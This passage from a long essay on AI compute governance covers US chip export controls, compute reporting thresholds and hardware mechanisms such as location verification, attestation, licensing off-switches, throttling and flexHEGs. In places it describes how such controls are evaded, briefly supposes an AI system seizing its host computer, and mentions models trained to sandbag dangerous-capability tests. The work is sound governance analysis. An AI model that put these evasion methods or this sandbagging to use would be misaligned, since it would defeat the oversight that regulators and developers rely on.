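The first objections concern those assumptions. A proof about software does not cover a bribed technician, a hardware flaw missing from the model, or an incomplete specification. An enormous amount of old, unverified software also remains in use, and an attacker needs only one way in. Other routes to catastrophe do not involve breaking into computers. A verified firewall does nothing against an engineered pathogen or an official whom an AI has persuaded to do something foolish. It also leaves the dangerous AI running on its owner's machines, where it can earn money, recruit helpers and try again.

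Time is the other difficulty. Ammann's programme ends in 2027, and she expects its most important applications to come later, from other people. Dalrymple's first thesis allowed up to 15 years to reach safe superhuman AI, and the programme has since changed course because AI was advancing faster than he had planned for.

On this evidence, hardening alone probably won't end the acute risk period unless AI progress slows or people find defences against biological attack and manipulation that are as dependable as a good proof. That is far from enough to justify one laboratory stopping the rest. Hardening can still reduce the need for restrictions, because each route to harm it closes removes one reason to interfere with other developers. A government or company that wants to restrict them should be able to name a route that remains open and explain how the restriction would close it.

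## 2022–January 2025: chip export limits and reporting of large training runs

While safety researchers argued about pivotal acts, the US government began to restrict foreign AI developers. Its stated concern was China's military, and its first rules had little to do with rogue AI. But armies and civilian laboratories use the same chips, so rules aimed at the military also limited civilian developers. By January 2025 the government had written rules that covered most of the world.

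### From military use to chip performance

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for export controls in a speech to a technology conference on 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Sanctions against Russia had also convinced him that export controls could do more than prevent an adversary from acquiring technology. He said the sanctions had imposed heavy costs on Russia and forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

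Under the old aim, a rival's progress was acceptable as long as the United States improved too. Under the new one it is not, because any advance in Chinese chipmaking shortens the US lead, regardless of who uses the chips.

The first rule followed three weeks later, on 7 October. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to anyone in China. The bureau would review most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant could justify approval. The rule also covered machines for making advanced chips, and Americans needed a licence to help a Chinese factory produce such chips.

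The bureau justified the limits by writing that China was using supercomputers and AI to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and watch its own citizens. The United States had long banned exports for Chinese military use. The law firm Akin Gump explained on Mondaq (2022) that many ordinary commercial goods already needed a licence if the seller knew they were for a military user. But China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between its civilian industry and its armed forces, and the bureau argued that this made it hard for sellers to know where a product would end up.

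It responded by controlling chips according to what they could do instead of who would use them. A hospital, an online shop and a weapons laboratory in China now faced the same performance threshold. Akin Gump pointed out that this was unusual, because most controls since the Cold War had covered weapons and their specialised ingredients, usually by agreement among many countries. The United States had adopted these rules alone, against one country, for essentially commercial goods several steps away from any weapon.

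TSMC's factories in Taiwan are outside ordinary American jurisdiction. The bureau applied its controls to them through a foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under American export law if its makers used certain American technology, software or tools. A Taiwanese factory can therefore break American law by shipping a chip to a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

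### How the rules measure a chip

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it exceeded both a limit on processing and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which calculated as fast as its leading H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was legal to sell and could still train large models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap in October 2023. As the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, the bureau dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on a clearer measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

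TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and TPP includes a factor of 2 because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Manufacturers usually include the factor of 2 in their advertised speeds, so TPP is normally the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length.

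NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes the chip can skip many zeros in the data, a shortcut called sparsity, which the bureau does not count. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* gives the speed without sparsity as 989 trillion, so the TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers gives almost the same TPP, because the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

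Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, apart from some consumer products. To stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones with the same combined performance, the bureau also set a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Exporters could send some less powerful chips to China if they first notified the bureau and it did not object.

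Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Either a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 would have put it in the notification band. Its fast memory, which TPP does not measure, also made it good at running trained models. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Numerical limits give exporters certainty but also let designers build chips that fall just below them.

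### Whom each extension bound

The October 2023 rule extended the controls to buyers in several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because the bureau feared that these buyers would pass chips on to China. It intended to approve most of their applications, but would presume denial if a buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The controls therefore also applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rules still largely did not cover renting computing time in someone else's foreign data centre, and the later argument over remote access concerns that gap.

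In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. The rule also claimed authority over more foreign-made chipmaking machines, including some covered because they contained a chip made with American tools. The bureau found such tools so common that it said exporters should presume any chip was made with them. The rule exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies with their own export controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

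The December rule also dealt with software keys, the codes that let a customer use a program or machine or renew the right to use it. The bureau clarified that a key falls under the same controls as the product it unlocks. A Chinese chip designer could therefore be unable to renew software it had used legally for years. For the designer, this works much like offline licensing of chips.

The stated aim had also broadened. The bureau treated China's plan for an "independent and controllable" chip industry as a threat in itself, because self-sufficiency would support China's armed forces. In 2022 someone could still describe the policy as the United States declining to sell its best chips. By 2024 it was closer to stopping China from making its own, much as Zimmerman's employer keeps the islander from building a boat.

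The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) put more of the burden of chip controls on foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs, and on the firms that package the chips afterwards. Some customers had misrepresented how powerful their designs were, and foundries could not always check. Under the new rule, an advanced chip counted as controlled unless an approved firm had designed or packaged it, or the foundry could show that it fell outside the limits. An honest but unknown start-up, in any country, therefore had to prove its case before it could get a chip made. The bureau judged its earlier controls effective but admitted that they had not entirely prevented chips from reaching China.

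### The AI Diffusion Rule

The widest rule came on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then exempted some destinations. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* divides the countries into three groups:

- Eighteen allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, were largely exempt.
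- About 120 countries could buy chips up to a cap.
- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not buy them.

The basic cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP in total through 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, enough for one large cluster but far fewer than the biggest American companies were buying each year. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls, and companies that met American security standards could buy more under a separate programme. Large American cloud companies could build data centres in capped countries with a general authorisation, but had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country.

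The rule also restricted where American developers could put their own models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), exporting a model's unpublished weights would need a licence if the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives security reasons for limiting chip exports, such as cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also says that the United States must not "offshore" AI and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". That is a reason to restrict friendly countries as well as enemies, since a friendly country with enough chips might build its own AI infrastructure.

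Friendly states objected for that reason. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the exempt allies, although the Union is a single market. A company in Poland, a NATO member, would have faced a cap that a company in neighbouring Germany would not. The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that selling chips to all EU members was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Israel, Switzerland and Singapore were also in the capped group.

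The controls were more coercive, in the philosophers' sense, toward the middle group than toward China. Chinese developers could do nothing to become eligible, so the United States was denying them chips without demanding anything in return. Poland, in the middle group, could get more chips if it accepted American conditions. Polish buyers had previously been free to order whatever they could pay for, so compared with that baseline, they had good reason to see this as a threat.

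The caps never took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration said the rule would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The bureau's earlier limits on China stayed in force.

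### Reporting, customer checks and inspections

Monitoring developed separately from the chip export limits, and the first American measure applied mainly to American companies. Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government when they trained or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

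No publicly known model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations at the time. A run that size would take 20,000 H100s about five months at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The order gave the government early notice of such a run but no power to stop it, and it relied on companies to report truthfully. Rivals and the public would see the reported information only if officials chose to publish it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California's SB 53, passed later in 2025, used the same threshold to define a frontier model.

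In January 2024 the Commerce Department made a second proposal, which would require American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' owners. The companies would keep most of these records themselves, but they would have to tell the government about any foreign customer whose work might produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. The government could then restrict or ban accounts from particular countries or people. The department had not adopted the proposal when Biden left office.

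As a side effect, these checks would have given Amazon, Google and Microsoft a reason to look more closely at customers who compete with them. All three rent out computing power and also build AI models or invest in companies that do, and they would have had to find out who was training a large model and roughly how. Companies that sell computing power already know something about how their customers use it, but the law would have required them to find out some of this.

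Both measures rely on reports, and *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposed a way to check them. Each AI chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including its data, code and intermediate weights. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that every stored fingerprint matched a declared run. They could also repeat small parts of a run to confirm that its record was genuine.

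Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of a developer's chips to have a good chance of detecting a secret run. Suppose the developer uses 1 per cent of its chips for the run, and each of those chips has stored at least one fingerprint from it. If inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they miss the run is 0.99^n. With 300 chips the chance is about 5 per cent, even if the developer owns a million.

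Inspectors could check the data and weights inside the data centre or on a computer that both sides trust, without taking them away. They would learn little beyond whether the developer had kept an agreed rule, so the checks would be acceptable even to rivals who would never hand over their secrets. But the sample must come from all the developer's chips, including any it has hidden, so somebody would need a reliable register of who owns advanced chips worldwide. A register good enough to verify a treaty could also be used to decide whom to cut off. The later dispute over the Chip Security Act, an American bill about locating exported chips, was partly about that double use.

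### Seeing a network and cutting it off

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this connection in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a hub becomes more useful as more people join it. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

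Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to receive payment for its oil. The United States could trace payments and help cut off banks without having had to build the network for either purpose.

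In AI, the power to collect information and the power to exclude customers strengthen each other. The government could use information from foundries and cloud companies to identify which customers to exclude. The threat of exclusion gives companies and governments a reason to share information they would otherwise withhold. Under the Diffusion Rule, for example, a data centre could get more chips by accepting American security and reporting standards. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to use the leading position of American and allied companies.

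Using export controls also weakens them, because the United States can no longer monitor or cut off customers who stop using American technology. In comments on the 2022 rule, companies warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to escape American law. The bureau responded by narrowing some controls and easing the transition for allied companies, but China had the strongest reason to stop using American technology and the least hope of an exemption. China also controls important supplies of its own. The day after the December 2024 rule, it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. China produces most of the world's supply of both.

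### What the controls did to Chinese developers

In December 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released V3, a model that compared well with leading American ones. Many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. V3's technical report said the final training run used 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which the American company Meta had released five months earlier, took about 31 million chip-hours on H100s.

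The $5.6 million figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of 2,048 chips. V3's training was still efficient, and the chip shortage probably encouraged this, since DeepSeek's engineers put much effort into working around the H800's slower connections. But the H800 was legal to export to China until October 2023, so V3 is evidence that the first rule had a large gap, and much weaker evidence about the rules that closed it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

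V3 also shows the limits of reporting thresholds. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply 6 by the number of weights active at each step and by the number of pieces of text (tokens) in the training data. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An American company could have trained the same model without reporting it, because that is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold.

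Later evidence suggests that the controls slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The series starts after the first rule, so there is no earlier gap in it to compare with. Better evidence of the cause comes from DeepSeek, which wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

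In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories could spend vast computing power on research, while serving existing customers used up most of his team's. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. If he was right about the shortage, the controls may have harmed Chinese developers more by limiting their experiments than by weakening any finished model.

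China's own chips had only partly filled the gap. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone had bought 485,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024. Kessler had an interest in giving a low figure, and Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. Quality was also a problem. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips, then gone back to Nvidia's.

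Smuggling makes every estimate less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Nvidia had a commercial interest in opposing the controls, but its lost sales did give Huawei paying customers and a reason to improve.

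The controls seem to have delayed Chinese developers by months, mostly by reducing their computing power, and to have strengthened China's effort to replace American suppliers. Braut-Hegghammer found the same trade-off after Osirak. However, China already had a large state chip programme before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of the stronger effort.

### Defence or containment?

One argument for calling the controls defensive is that no state owes a military rival its best technology, and that refusing to sell it destroys nothing and can be reversed. Where civilian and military users share both chips and expertise, a rule that allowed sales to civilians would also let the army get the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security told its critics that it had taken a "scalpel approach", and the 2023 limits did not cover most consumer chips. Sullivan denied in April 2023 that the measures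 were a "technology blockade". By December 2024 the Bureau was also warning that AI might help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, a concern much closer to those of AI safety researchers.

China has called the policy containment from the start. In October 2022 its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. That December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, where the United States replied that national security was not a matter for trade judges. In January 2025 China's commerce ministry called the Diffusion Rule another example of the United States stretching the concept of national security. China is not a neutral critic, since itограничes its own exports for strategic reasons and heavily subsidises its chip industry. Still, "containment" fits a policy under which the United States seeks the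 largest possible lead and treats a rival's self-sufficiency as a threat.

American law makes the two cases hard to separate. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2023, national security requires leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. Holding back a commercial competitor can therefore count as defence, and the United States would have a security reason to slow almost any advance by a Chinese laboratory, even a peaceful one.

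The safety argument for the chip controls is weaker because they do not distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. The controls do not depend on what a developer's models can do or how it tests them, so a cautious laboratory in Shanghai loses access to chips that a careless one in California can still buy. At most, the controls reduce the number of projects near the frontier and give the leaders more time, which helps only if the leaders use some of it for safety.

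Later decisions weakened the military argument as well. In August 2025, four months after stopping sales of the H20 to China, the Trump administration agreed to let them resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, which did not make the chips less useful to an army. In July, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had defended resuming sales on the grounds that selling China enough chips would get its developers addicted to American technology. This plan to preserve a chokepoint works only if the chips are good enough for Chinese developers to depend on.

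## 2023–2026: designs for chips that report, limit or stop computation

Export controls apply mainly at the point of sale. After that, officials rely on paperwork and inspections to learn where a chip went, and smugglers can forge the paperwork and deceive the inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle restricted equipment to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the group allegedly set out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for inspectors to count.

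A genuine chip can answer a coded challenge that a replica cannot. Researchers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or on a chip that report, verify or limit how people use it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of controlling compute, from cloud billing records to off-switches, on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already exist as working systems. "Near-term" ones still have to be built, but engineers know how to build them. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to one. The ratings come from one author's reading of published work, not from tests, and secret work inside chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along.

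The designs below run from the least to the most power for someone other than the chip's owner.

| Design | What an outsider gains | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Knowledge of roughly where the chip is | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance |
| Attestation | Knowledge of what the chip is running | Near-term on existing commercial features; requires R&D against determined attackers |
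| Limits on links | A fixed cap on how many chips can work together | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits on the building's equipment |
| Offline licensing | A decision, at each renewal, on whether the chip keeps its full speed | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in many security blocks | The same decision, in a form much harder to evade | Requires R&D |
| Gradual throttling | A choice of when to slow the chip and by how much | Published after the review |

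### Where a chip is

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is unreliable for locating chips because people can fake its signals and data-centre walls often block them. In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared the alternatives and found timed replies the most promising.

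A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

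A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Bangkok, the chip could still be in mainland China, because the southern edge of Yunnan is less than 1,000 kilometres away. The regulator would need a faster reply or a second server to rule that out.

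A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away, or only that the signal took a detour. A LessWrong post, *ai compute governance verifying ai chip location*, warns that network congestion alone could cause many false alarms. Regulators can therefore use fast replies to clear a chip, but a slow or missing reply only gives them a reason to investigate further. It may be a good reason if thousands of chips go silent together, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) treats as a warning that somebody is trying to evade the rules.

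Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to cheat. An owner can delay replies to blur a chip's position, or use a private line faster than the ordinary internet to make the chip seem closer than it is. Somebody who takes over a landmark server can invent the timings. The countermeasures are to register each chip at an address and to put many landmarks near places with a smuggling problem. A harder attack is to extract the chip's secret key and install it in another device near the landmark, which then answers in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method recognised the right chip up to 100 per cent of the time, but only in small tests.

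Location verification is the design closest to being used. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million, and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari draws on the same IAPS report but gives less than $1 million over several years for the whole system. Either sum is small for Nvidia. A major limitation is that the method cannot locate a chip until somebody installs it and connects it to a network, and smugglers can divert it before then.

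The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location verification on exported chips. Verification alone would not limit computing, but IAPS raised the possibility in 2024 that regulators might later remotely lock chips found in restricted places. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips work only if they prove their location. A chip that could not connect to do so would then stop working, just as a smuggled one would. The same hardware could be used for reporting location and for locking the chip, so a firmware change would be enough to add the lock.

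### What a chip is running

Attestation is a signed report from a chip about its own state. The H100 already produces such reports for cloud customers who want to keep their data secret from the company that owns the machine. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip, the chip starts up only with properly signed firmware, and a separate processor can check a signed statement of the chip's configuration. Ansari describes how a developer might use the same features to convince a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, or had stayed below a limit on training compute, without revealing its data or weights. The fingerprints of model weights that Shavit proposed in 2023 would serve a similar purpose.

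Cloud companies can learn something about a customer's work without specially designed chips. In one set of tests, software that analysed data such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. However, nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work, and a regulator would worry about them most.

Attestation also has weaknesses. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, noted that the protection on AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Frontier runs use thousands of chips. Intel's SGX, an older system for protecting programs from a computer's owner, has a long history of successful attacks. The H100 also contains counters that record how many operations it has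 performed, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and they can be reached through the firmware. The chip's security features are meant for customers who share a cloud machine and do not protect it from an owner who has physical access and a voltage probe.

If a chip only reports on its computation, its owner can still run anything on it. The pressure on the owner comes from how others respond when a report is missing or shows something they dislike.

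### How many chips can work together

Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so limiting the speed of their links restricts what the owner can train. Under what Ansari calls a "fixed set", a chip would communicate quickly with a fixed group of partners and slowly with everything else. The Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second for communication outside the group.

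A full set of updates for a model with 500 billion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A group of chips sending it through one link would need 2.5 seconds at the Nvidia H800's 400 gigabytes a second, but nearly 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. At the slower speed, chips that had to do this after every training step would spend almost all their time waiting.

But developers have learned to exchange results less often. Volunteers and companies trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on groups of chips across several continents that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Its updates would have taken about 20 seconds to pass through the slow link, so the limit would hardly have slowed training. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models of comparable quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and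 colleagues (2025) want a worldwide means of pausing large training runs, but even they call the long-term value of limits on links "increasingly questionable" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

Nobody has published an analysis of which limit would stop frontier training and still allow climate models and other scientific work. Data centres could install slow cables within a year, but inspectors would then have to check that nobody had replaced them. A limit inside the chip would be harder to remove but would take years to develop. One advantage for buyers is that the manufacturer would set this limit at the factory, so no official could later tighten it for a customer the government no longer favoured.

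### Licences that run out

Offline licensing lets an outsider decide at every renewal whether a chip can keep running normally. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licences to temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a set amount of work, such as a number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows. The owner can load the next licence from a memory stick, so the chip never needs an internet connection. In a design from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors that work in a related way, with some features locked until the customer pays for them.

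The effect on a training run is easy to calculate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run takes

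2 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days.

If the licences last 30 days and the authority declines to renew them, 28 days of work remain. At 1 per cent speed, that work would take about 2,800 days, or more than seven and a half years.

A developer with 20,000 chips would finish the same run in 29 days, before the first licence expired. The authority therefore has to consider how much work a customer's licences allow across all its chips, and give large clusters shorter licences. A developer that loses its licence also keeps the half-trained model, and could copy it to older chips that have no lock.

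In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie argued that manufacturers might add offline licensing to existing chips within a year through a firmware update. The chip would need three fairly common features. It must accept only signed firmware, so that the owner can't install their own version without the licence check. It must reject older firmware, so that the owner can't return to a version that predates the check. And it needs secure permanent memory to record which licences it has used. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three.

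Petrie's estimate differs from Ansari's "requires R&D" mainly because Petrie and Ansari assume different opponents. Firmware might stop a company that wants to avoid paperwork. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate firmware's resistance to tampering as low, and Petrie accepted that someone with expensive equipment might defeat it, though perhaps not reliably on thousands of chips.

The firmware approach also raises a more serious question of consent than any other design here. A laboratory whose working chips gain a lock through an update has a much stronger complaint on Wertheimer's test than a buyer who knowingly ordered a chip with a lock.

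### Thousands of small off-switches

An attacker may need to defeat only one lock to get past firmware controls. To remove this weakness, Petrie (2025) proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, be scattered across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does it only while it has an allowance left.

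1. When the chip powers on, the allowance in each block is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises the chip.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

The random number prevents an owner from using a licence twice. The chip stops by default because an "off" signal might not reach a chip in a shielded building at an unknown address.

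A thief who wants to use the chip has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. That takes thousands of successes on every chip, whereas an attacker in computer security usually needs only one. Petrie estimates that a block would take about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. He also suggests mixing several types of block, some without cryptography, so that breaking one code would not unlock the whole chip.

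No manufacturer has made such a chip, and nobody has attacked one in a laboratory. Ansari doubts the estimate of 40,000 transistors because payment-card makers have found that circuits need noticeably more space to withstand probing and sudden voltage changes. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be very expensive. Ansari thinks a state would more likely plant a flaw during design or manufacture, because that would affect every chip in a production run.

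The scheme would also need a lot of administration. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which would require 2 billion signatures daily. Licences that lasted several days would leave time to restore a failed connection to the authoriser or to send new licences by satellite. They wouldn't help after a power cut, because every allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts.

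### Slowing a chip by degrees

An off-switch stops everything on a chip, including work unrelated to AI. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) describes a more selective design. It restricts the fast memory inside the chip, which AI models use heavily, by reducing its capacity, slowing its response or limiting how much data it can deliver at once.

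Different restrictions slow different parts of a model's work. Cutting the main on-chip memory to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by up to 80 per cent but barely changed the speed of answer generation. Adding delay to the same memory mainly slowed answer generation and had little effect on prompt processing. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. The extra circuits would take up negligible space because chips already contain similar ones for other purposes.

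These results come from a simulation of an A100, the Nvidia chip before the H100, running models rather than training them. Slowing a model is also a weaker limit than stopping it, because an owner with five times as many chips can make up for an 80 per cent cut in speed.

Ma and Forzani are less concerned with smugglers than with an AI system that has gained control of the computer it runs on. Such a system could rewrite any safeguard in software, so they put theirs where software cannot reach it. They leave open how anyone would notice that the system had become dangerous. The signal to slow down might come from a detector on the chip, which would need better methods of interpreting AI models than now exist, or from an outside authority's signed order. That authority could slow a laboratory's computation by 20 per cent one day and 80 per cent the next, and the laboratory might not know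 whether the reason was safety.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), combines nearly all of these functions in one device. The idea came from Dalrymple, and ARIA commissioned a three-part study, which he wrote with Ammann, Petrie and Onni Aarne.

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a small second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor. If sensors detected someone trying to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and, in some versions, blow microscopic fuses, ruining the AI chip. Nobody could set off this response remotely, because its circuits would have no connection to the guarantee processor.

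The guarantee processor can sign statements about the chip's work and combine them with statements from other devices. For example, each device could send its partial results with a receipt recording how much computation went into them. A regulator could trace the receipts back to the random numbers at the start of training and add up the compute behind a finished model. The developer could then prove that the total was below an agreed limit without disclosing the exact figure, the data or the method.

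The device can also enforce rules. It might block training runs above a certain size unless the developer has a licence, or stop a run when the model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. It might encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. Owners would have to install updates regularly, perhaps every three months, and these updates could change the rules as people learned more about the risks.

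The guarantee processor can inspect a computation but cannot determine its purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for flaws in software, which a user could run either to repair the flaws or to exploit them. Tests of dangerous abilities are also limited, since a developer might train a model to do badly on them.

FlexHEGs have been designed but not built. Their designers are confident that some version will work, but expect early ones to be less secure and to support only simple rules. The designers suggest starting with the security features of current chips and a custom network controller, which would act as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers. Locks, seals, sensors and cameras would protect the equipment.

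### Who signs the rules

The same device can help two countries check on each other or let one control the other, depending on whose signature the guarantee processor accepts.

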